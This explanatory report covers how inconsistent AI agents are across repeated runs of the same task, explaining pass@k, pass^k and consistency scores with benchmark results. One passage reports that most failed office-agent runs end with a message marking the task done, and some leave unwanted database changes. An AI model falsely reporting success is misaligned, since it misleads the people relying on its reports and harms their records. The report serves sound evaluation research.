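# Inconsistency of web and coding agents on long tasks: how it appears and how it is measured

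## Agents, runs and long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in repeated steps until it finishes a task or gives up. Web agents look things up, fill in forms and place orders, while coding agents read, edit and test software. An agent given the same task twice from the same starting point may succeed once and fail once. This inconsistency makes it hard to rely on an agent without checking every result. It also means that a score from a single round of tests depends partly on luck.

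*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent on the same task, with the same settings and starting files. The task was to change Paginator, a class that splits a long list into pages in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. A programmer should be able to loop over the class directly and get one page after another. In one run, the agent assumed it knew which file held the class and searched only that file. The file was the right one, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the other run, it searched the whole surrounding directory, examined the code more carefully, found the correct place and succeeded.

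Such cases raise three questions. How do runs of the same task differ in their results and in the steps that lead to them? How does the length of a task affect its runs? The Paginator change needs only one new method, but people also give agents much larger jobs, such as adding login to a web application. And can we use short tests, which are easy to repeat, to predict how an agent will behave over hours of work?

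### What happens inside a run

The model only reads and produces text, in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. It supplies the model's tools, manages what the model reads and ends the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

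A step is one action by the agent and the response it gets back. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from a fresh start until the agent stops, and its trajectory is the ordered record of its steps. Bjarnason and colleagues write the trajectory as an opening context C₁, followed by a model output G₁, a tool response R₁, then G₂, R₂, and so on to the last step. The model produces each output from everything before it, so a different word in G₁ can alter every later step.

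A run with hundreds of tool calls can produce a trajectory too long for the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the conversation passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items; Bolin calls this compaction. From then on, the model works from a condensed version of its earlier steps, which seldom happens in short tasks.

Terms vary from paper to paper. Many researchers say "scaffold" instead of "harness", and "trial" or "episode" instead of "run". But they broadly agree that an agent is a model and a harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it this way, as do Bjarnason and colleagues. Changing the harness therefore produces a different agent even if the model stays the same, so a fair test of consistency holds both fixed.

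Randomness comes in when the model picks its next token. At each position the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, then picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the only two likely tokens are "search", with a score of 2, and "check", with a score of 1. The model picks "search" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. By convention, temperature 0 means always picking the token with the highest score. Researchers who want to observe variation choose a higher temperature. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), for example, sets it to 0.7.

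Runs of the same task can differ even at temperature 0. Both Paginator runs used temperature 0, and they diverged in the model's reasoning at such a choice, where one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The words in the example above are real, but the scores are invented. The software and hardware that compute the scores introduce tiny numerical differences, which can change which token is chosen when two score almost the same.

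### How a benchmark scores a run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a starting state and a checker, which is a test, program or person that judges whether the result is a success. For every run, the evaluators set up a fresh copy of the starting state, let the agent work until it stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens, and then apply the checker. The result is usually pass or fail, and the pass rate across all tasks estimates pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. If the evaluators run each task several times, they can also estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

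Checkers mostly examine what the agent has changed rather than what it reports. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by reporting a successful booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Five benchmarks recur in research on agents:

- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects, the Paginator task among them. The agent edits the project's code and passes only if hidden tests confirm both that the edit resolves the issue and that nothing else has broken.
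- **OSWorld**, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, has 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, which the agent operates by mouse and keyboard. A script written for each task inspects the files, settings or other traces that the agent leaves behind.
- **WebArena**, from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. Its checkers test whether the agent reached the goal, by whatever route.
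- **τ-bench**, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a rulebook, and a second language model that plays the customer. The checker compares the final database with the one correct end state and looks for required facts in the agent's replies.
- **GAIA**, from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, has 466 questions that call for browsing, reading files or using other tools, such as finding the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial. Each has one short correct answer, which the checker matches almost exactly.

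"The same task" means something slightly different in each benchmark. WebArena's sites run on the evaluators' own machines, and a script resets them to an identical state before every run. In τ-bench, the database also starts out identical, but the simulated customer words its requests differently each time. In GAIA, agents use the open web, where a page may have changed since the previous run. Part of the variation between runs can therefore come from the environment rather than the agent, and comparisons of consistency across benchmarks have to account for this.

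Checkers also have faults. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the rulebook by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Zhou and colleagues use a language model as the checker for WebArena questions with loosely worded answers, and Anthropic lists non-determinism as one weakness of such checkers.

SWE-bench Verified has had the most problems of the five. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 issues, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset that software developers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some hidden tests still reject correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the problems and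 their solutions in training. Both faults probably make agents look more consistent than they are, because a model that has memorised a fix will tend to pass every time, and a test that rejects correct solutions will tend to fail them every time.

### Two meanings of "long"

Researchers measure the length of a task either by the time a skilled person needs to do it or by the number of steps an agent takes.

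Task length is more commonly measured by how long the task takes a human. This is the basis of the time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains that a two-hour task is one that takes a human expert two hours, a point that readers often misunderstand. An agent that completes it is typically several times faster, largely because it takes fewer actions. It often writes a program in one go where a person would build it up piece by piece, and it has to look up less. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex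 system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

For each task, Khanal and colleagues record how long it takes a person and a separate estimate of how many tool calls a correct solution should need. They sort tasks by human time into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (120 or more). Adding login across several parts of a web service, for example, is a long task. In their pilot study, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while coding tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25.

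The kind of work involved may explain this. A typical long document task in the collection is to find contradictions between several policy documents. A person spends most of the hour reading, but an agent can load each document with one call and compare them all in a single response. A coding agent, by contrast, has to make an edit, run the tests, read the error and edit again. It cannot skip ahead, because it has no error message to read until the tests have run.

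The tool-call counts are rough estimates of what a correct solution requires, and an agent that takes unnecessary steps may use many more. The human times are also rough estimates, which the researchers compared with their own working times on a sample of the tasks. Still, a threefold gap in tool calls between tasks that take people equally long is too large to ignore. If agents go wrong because each step is another chance for error, task length should be measured in tool calls, which makes the coding task longer, but human time may be the better measure if they go wrong because the thinking is hard.

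The benchmarks do not share a definition of a long task either. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had developers estimate how long each fix would take, and they put 196 of the 500 at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour. Mialon and colleagues grade GAIA questions into three levels, roughly by how many steps and tools the human question-writers needed. Zhou and colleagues describe WebArena's tasks as long-horizon and required the task writers to create tasks that could not be completed in just one or two actions. A finding about long tasks from one of these benchmarks may not concern tasks that are long by another's definition.

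### Inconsistency and inability

An agent that fails a task every time is useless for that task, but it is perfectly consistent, unlike an agent that fails every other time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) make consistency one of four dimensions of reliability and hold that all four are independent of raw capability. They define a consistent system as one that behaves the same way on repeated runs under identical conditions, whether or not that behaviour is good. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes consistency as the same outcome reached by a similar trajectory, since two runs can both succeed by quite different routes.

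An agent's success rate and its consistency are different properties. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, two runs have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is zero when p is 0 or 1, peaks at 50% when p is 0.5, and is still 18% when p is 0.9. An agent that improves from almost never succeeding at a task to succeeding about half the time therefore becomes less consistent.

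If p, the agent's chance of success on each run, is one half and a checker is available, running the agent again is a sensible response to failure. If p is zero, rerunning it won't help, and the agent needs a better model, better tools or clearer instructions. A single failed run could come from either case. Even three failures in a row are weak evidence that the agent can't do the task, since an agent that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight.

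Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many runs, the task or its checker is usually broken. OpenAI found such a task in SWE-bench Verified. Its hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the issue the agent reads. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function will therefore fail every run.

Average scores don't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose agent A always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the other half, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A user can learn which tasks agent A solves and rely on it for those, but agent B can fail any task, so the user has to check every result.

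## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and both equal pass@1 when k = 1. Agents A and B have the same pass@1 but differ in both measures at larger k.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Agent A has p = 1 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest, so both measures average 50% across the tasks for any k. Agent B has p = 0.5 on every task. It has a 3.1% chance (0.5⁵) of failing five times in a row and the same chance of succeeding five times in a row, so its pass@5 is 96.9% and its pass^5 is 3.1%.

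| Runs (k) | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

### Estimating both measures from a few runs

In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate both measures from these two numbers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the formula for pass@k, a measure they credit to earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. Yao and colleagues give the matching one for pass^k:

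pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formulas give the share of groups of k runs that contain at least one success and the share that contain only successes. The evaluators calculate both shares for each task, then average each one over all tasks.

Suppose an agent passes three of five runs and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes, one contains two failures, and six contain one of each. Pass^2 is therefore 3/10, or 30%, and pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

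Substituting the observed success rate of 60% for p in the formulas amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so a single successful run can count twice. This substitution gives 36% for pass^2 and 84% for pass@2. If the true p is 0.5 and every task gets five runs, it gives an average pass^2 of 30%, while the counting formula averages 25%, the true value.

The counting formula is very coarse when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that passes eight of ten runs, and puts the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience at 2.2%, which is C(8, 8)/C(10, 8), or 1/45. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time. One more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. These jumps average out over hundreds of tasks, but an estimate for a single task needs many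 more runs than k. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs, so that three runs all succeed with probability 0.75³, or 42%. This calculation is correct for a single task, but its result is too low if 75% is an average over tasks of different difficulty. If an agent passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 50%, and squaring that gives 25%. Its true pass^2 is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. If p is the success rate on each task, the average of pᵏ is larger than the average p raised to the power k for any k above 1, unless p is the same on every task. Calculating pass@k from the average success rate gives a result that is too high.

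Raising pass@1 to the fifth power greatly underestimates pass^5 on real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, while the estimate is only about 10%. A weaker agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, while the estimate is about 0.5%.

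The mistake also appears in the literature. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) correctly calculates a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of about 34% for an agent with a 70% success rate on a single flight-rebooking task. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) presents the same two figures as empirical results from a set of tasks. A benchmark could produce both figures only if the agent's success rate were about 70% on every task.

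Raising pass@1 to the power k gives the probability that an agent completes k tasks drawn at random, with one run each. Agents A and B both have a 3.1% chance of completing five such tasks. Pass^k instead measures repeated success on the same task, so an agent with a high pass^k can still fail often on a mixed queue of work.

### Repeated runs in customer service and office work

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 along with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because a company serving millions of customers needs an agent that treats the same request correctly however the customer words it. The best agent they tested, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Some later papers misquote the pass^8 figure as pass@8, but pass@8 can never be lower than pass@1. If every retail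 task had been equally hard for the agent, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some of them nearly every time.

Newer models show the same pattern with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 office tasks at five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. The tasks are synthetic reconstructions of confidential business cases. The agent has to follow a written policy, ask a simulated user for missing details, and use tools that read or change the organisation's records. The tasks are short, averaging four to nine actions depending on the organisation, so length can't be the main reason for failure. Each model attempted every task 20 times, always from a fresh copy of the same records.

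Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and close the ticket with the right resolution. The checker compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database with the hash of the correct end state. The agent can take any route to that state, but a wrong value, a missing record or an unwanted change fails the run. On 30 of the tasks, including this one, a language model also checks the agent's last message, here for a warning that the room is subject to availability. The other 477 tasks have no such check, so a run can pass even if the agent misreports what it did.

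Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had the highest pass@1, at 66.50%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. Raising 0.665 to the power 20 would have predicted about 0.03%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell much further, from 57.37% to 17.60%. The number of tasks that each model never, sometimes or always passed explains the difference:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
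|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real versions of agents A and B. Their pass@1 scores are about one point apart, but GPT-6 Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi-K3 solved far more tasks at least once.

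The two headline figures for pass^20 are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the power 20, because the counting formula gives zero for any task with even one failure and so hardly separates the weaker models. With their method, a task passed 19 times out of 20 still contributes 36%. This biases the estimate upward. A task with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, but their method would give 26% on average. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is the share of tasks that it passed in all 20 runs, 241 of 507. The same share for Kimi-K3 is 13.4%, so the gap between the two models is wider than the difference between their headline figures. For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.62%, while Microsoft reports that the model passed 25.25% of tasks in all 20 runs.

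### Whether a checker can pick the good run

Pass@k describes what a user gets only if something can pick a successful run out of the k. Chen and colleagues call this selector an oracle that already knows the tests. They measured its effect with Codex-S, an early OpenAI model that wrote single Python functions and is not the coding agent now called Codex. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the researchers used the real tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 attempts depended on having the tests.

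Real checkers are usually weaker than an oracle. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that unit tests and language-model judges let some wrong solutions through. Suppose a checker accepts every correct run and 5% of the wrong ones, and a user reruns the agent until the checker accepts a result. About 95% of the accepted results will be correct if the agent succeeds on half of its runs, but only about 17% will be if it succeeds on one run in a hundred. Allowing more reruns won't raise that percentage.

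In office work, a failed run can look much like a successful one. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended cleanly, with a final message that marked the task as done and asked no question. In 81%, it had also made at least one tool call meant to change the records, and in 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A checker that relied on all three signs would have accepted 53,697 failed runs. The same models had only 41,827 successful runs, so even if the checker accepted all of those, fewer than 44% of the runs it accepted would have been correct. A company that wants to pick out the successful runs needs something closer to the benchmark's own checker, but that checker compares the records with a known correct end state, which nobody has written for a new request.

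Even a perfect checker may catch an error only after the agent has acted. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left an unwanted change in the database. The benchmark discards the damaged copy before the next run, but a company has only one live database. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the next attempt starts from records that already contain the mistake. Kimi-K3 passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but a help desk could get near that figure only by trying each request repeatedly on a fresh copy and applying a correct result to the live database. Coding agents usually work this way already, since a programmer can delete a failed edit before it reaches anyone else.

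Pass@k suits work where a good checker exists and failed runs do no harm, such as proposing several fixes for a bug that a reliable test reproduces. When every run takes effect, as in answering customers or running the same job every night, pass^k is more suitable. Anthropic gives similar advice. Pass@1 is enough for estimating how many of a thousand requests like those in the benchmark will fail, because the expected number is the same whether the failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many.

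Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also treats a high pass@k as a possible early sign of progress, because if a model can solve a problem even occasionally, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. This gives researchers a reason to report pass@k, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on today's agent.

The choice of measure can also affect how developers set up an agent. Chen and colleagues found that one small model had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who tunes for pass@k may therefore make the agent less consistent.

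### Does pass^k depend too much on k and on the tasks?

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) argues that anything looks good if k is large enough. If rolling one particular face of a 20-sided die counts as a pass, the die has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He thinks pass^k is much closer to what people want from agents, but a large k can also make a reliable agent look bad on that measure. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^100 of only 37%.

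Agents can rank differently at different values of k, so a single value of pass^k is a poor basis for ranking them. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-6 Astra by seven points at k = 1, but GPT-6 Astra is far ahead at k = 20. One remedy is to report scores for a range of k, as *APEX-Accounting* (2026) does for both pass@k and pass^k at every k from 1 to 8. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and pass@k approaches the share that it can solve at all.

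Users can choose k based on how many times in a row they need the agent to succeed. A company that runs the same payroll job every week might choose k = 52. To have a 90% chance of a year without failure, its agent would need to succeed on 99.8% of runs. Twenty successes in 20 runs would not be enough to establish that rate, because an agent with a 95% success rate would get the same result more than a third of the time.

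More seriously, pass^k magnifies occasional faults in the benchmark. If a checker rejects 2% of correct runs, an agent that always solves the task will have a pass@1 of 98% but a pass^20 of 67%. Ambiguous tasks have a similar effect. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, the checker accepts only one, and the agent picks between them at random, the task will count for half in pass@1 and almost nothing in pass^20. A checker that rejects every run, however, lowers all three measures equally.

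A checker can also reject a run for being better than expected. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. An agent that finds such a loophole only in some runs will look inconsistent. When a benchmark gives partial scores, the ranking of agents can also depend on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared the ranking by pass^3 at its usual pass mark of 0.75 with the rankings at other marks. The correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was at least 0.89 for marks from 0.70 to 0.80 but fell to 0.74 at 0.90.

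These faults are probably too few to explain the main results. Yao and colleagues examined one run of each of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and traced 4 of the 40 failures (3.5% of all tasks) to typing errors or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then corrected. Even if they missed a few more, these could account for only a small part of the drop from 61.2% to below 25%.

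ThinkingBox-Bench has faults. In an audit of the simulated user, two language models flagged 6.3% of its replies as unsupported or contradictory, although two human reviewers each confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they saw. But Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, so a perfect record was possible on those tasks despite any faults in the checker or the simulated user. Kimi-K3 failed one or more runs on at least 173 of them. Some of those failures may have been technical, because Li and colleagues count a run as failed if the connection to the model breaks down, which could happen more often with one model than another.

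Pass^k also combines ability with consistency, since an agent that fails every run scores zero despite being consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore measures outcome consistency separately from the success rate.

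## Consistency as a property separate from accuracy

Outcome consistency is how far repeated runs of a task agree in succeeding or failing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* illustrates low outcome consistency with an airline's customer-service agent that might get the same refund request five times, approve it three times and refuse it twice, giving customers with identical cases opposite answers. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also measure trajectory consistency, which is how alike the agent's actions are from run to run, and resource consistency, which is how stable its cost, time and number of calls are. Each score goes from 0 to 1.

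### How the three scores work

To measure outcome consistency, evaluators run each task several times, compute the share of successful runs, p̂, and score the task as (2p̂ − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two, as in the refund example. Agent A, which always solves the same half of a benchmark, has a true score of 1, while Agent B, which has an even chance of solving each task, has a true score of 0.

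Trajectory consistency needs two scores, because runs can contain the same actions in a different order. Suppose a coding agent fixes the same bug in three runs:

- Run 1: search, read, edit, test
- Run 2: read, search, edit, test
- Run 3: read, read, edit, test

One score compares how often each action occurs. If two runs have action frequencies P and Q, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

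JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a)),

where each sum covers every action a. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the runs have no action in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs. Runs 1 and 2 contain each of the four actions once, so they score 1. Run 3 has no search and two reads, which puts its divergence from either of the others at 0.16 and the score at 0.84. Princeton's *Methodology* page takes the square root of the divergence first, which would lower that 0.84 to 0.61.

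The other score compares the order of actions. It is based on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. The distance is divided by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted from 1, so a higher score means more similar order. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two changes out of four, so the pair scores 0.5. Run 3 is one replacement away from either of the others, so both of its pairs score 0.75. Runs 1 and 2 are therefore the least similar pair by order, although they are the most similar by frequency.

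To score resource consistency, evaluators compute each resource's coefficient of variation across runs (the standard deviation divided by the mean), average the coefficients, and take exp(−average). If two runs cost $1 and $3 but take equally long, the coefficients are 0.5 for cost and 0 for time, and the score for these two resources is exp(−0.25), or 0.78. The *Methodology* page lists six resources: cost, time, calls to the model, actions, errors and response time per call. Response time depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are, so an agent can score lower because of something outside its control.

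The paper's appendix includes only successful runs in resource consistency, while the web page includes all runs. An agent that sometimes loops until it hits a limit would look much less stable under the web page's rule.

### What a high outcome score can mean

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answers only 12.9% of questions correctly has an outcome consistency of 0.84, which ties for the highest among 15 agents with one that answers 79.2% correctly. Faults in the harness can also inflate the score. The Princeton team discovered that a missing import had made its agents fail every GAIA task that came with an Excel file, so those tasks counted as perfectly consistent.

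Accuracy also sets a minimum for the score. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², for the same reason that pass^k can't be lower than pass@1 raised to the power k. The minimum is zero at an accuracy of 50% and 0.64 at 90%. For the agent with 12.9% accuracy it is 0.55, so low accuracy alone guaranteed more than half of its 0.84 score. Another agent on the same page has an accuracy of 54.7% and scores 0.76, although its minimum is only 0.01. Its score is more informative because its runs could have disagreed far more.

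A small number of runs inflates the score too. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, five runs will all agree 1 time in 16, split four to one 5 times in 16, and split three to two 10 times in 16. The average score is then 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2, although the true value is 0. With K runs, the measured score is too high on average by (1 − true score)/K. For five runs, multiplying the measured score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 corrects for this, turning 0.84 into 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.50. The correction doesn't change the ranking if every agent has five runs, but an uncorrected score from five runs is not comparable with one from twenty.

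Older Princeton figures use a different formula, which divides an overly large estimate of the variance by the variance that the observed success rate allows. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever the runs disagree at all, which makes the score negative, and the software sets negative scores to 0. The old score is therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The team's blog post *New Paper* reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75% with this formula. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which also uses it, the best agent scores 0.77 and the worst 0.31, meaning that all five runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks for the best agent and 8 for the worst. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper uses (2p̂ − 1)².

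### Fifteen models from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted each task five times, using 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 were left out because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The team set the temperature to 0 where it could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran on their providers' defaults. The researchers acknowledge that agents may be less consistent in ordinary use, where a higher temperature can give better results.

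They also reran the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated tool failures and with altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that the agent keeps under changed conditions. Predictability depends on how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

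Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

The researchers also found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper, the 15 agents average between 0.77 and 0.90 for action frequencies and between 0.58 and 0.78 for order. The researchers attribute the difference to unstable planning, but repeated actions could also account for some of it. If one run performs each action once and another performs each action twice before moving on, the relative frequencies are identical but the order score is 0.5.

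Rewording the instructions greatly reduced some agents' accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. On GAIA, one agent then kept only 66% of its normal accuracy, while another kept all of it. Simulated tool failures did less damage, and 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but not with casual wording. However, the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, 20% of calls initially fail, but the testing software retries each one up to three times with rising odds of success, so the agent has to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls.

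Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also explain part of the result. Small models fail more tasks on every run, which raises their outcome consistency. According to the *Methodology* page, trajectory scores compare only successful runs, so a weak model's score comes only from tasks it solved at least twice. These are probably the easier tasks, with less room for variation.

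The tracker's current figures include models released in the first half of 2026. The table shows five of the 15, averaged over both benchmarks:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome | Action frequencies | Action order | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
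| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 27 points and outcome consistency by 0.12, but the order of actions became less consistent. The combined consistency score therefore rose only from 0.73 to 0.77.

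An agent can also be much more consistent on one benchmark than on the other. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a combined consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The gap is smaller for Google's models. On Princeton's *Provider* page, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.78 on τ-bench and 0.75 on GAIA.

### Does consistency follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that it does not, and that developers need to work on consistency directly. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

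1. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency.
2. Today's agents are far enough from perfect accuracy for that difference to matter.
3. Over two years of new models, accuracy has risen much more than reliability.
4. Better models will therefore not become consistent automatically, so developers should measure consistency and train for it.

Models with equal accuracy can differ in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do on ThinkingBox-Bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.8% against 52.5%) but has lower outcome consistency (0.60 against 0.73).

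The researchers acknowledge in their Appendix B that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but they call this "practically vacuous" as a reason to rely on making agents more capable. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and evaluators keep introducing harder benchmarks as models improve. The minimum possible consistency at a given accuracy supports their position. At 80% accuracy, about the best average on the tracker, outcome consistency could still be as low as 0.36, and accuracy has to reach 95% before the minimum passes 0.8.

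The researchers' reply holds for people who keep giving agents tasks at the edge of their ability. It may not apply to someone who gives an agent the same kind of work year after year, because new benchmarks won't make that work harder. If better models bring the success rate on a company's refund requests from 80% to 99%, outcome consistency on those requests will be at least 0.96, even if nobody trained the models to be consistent.

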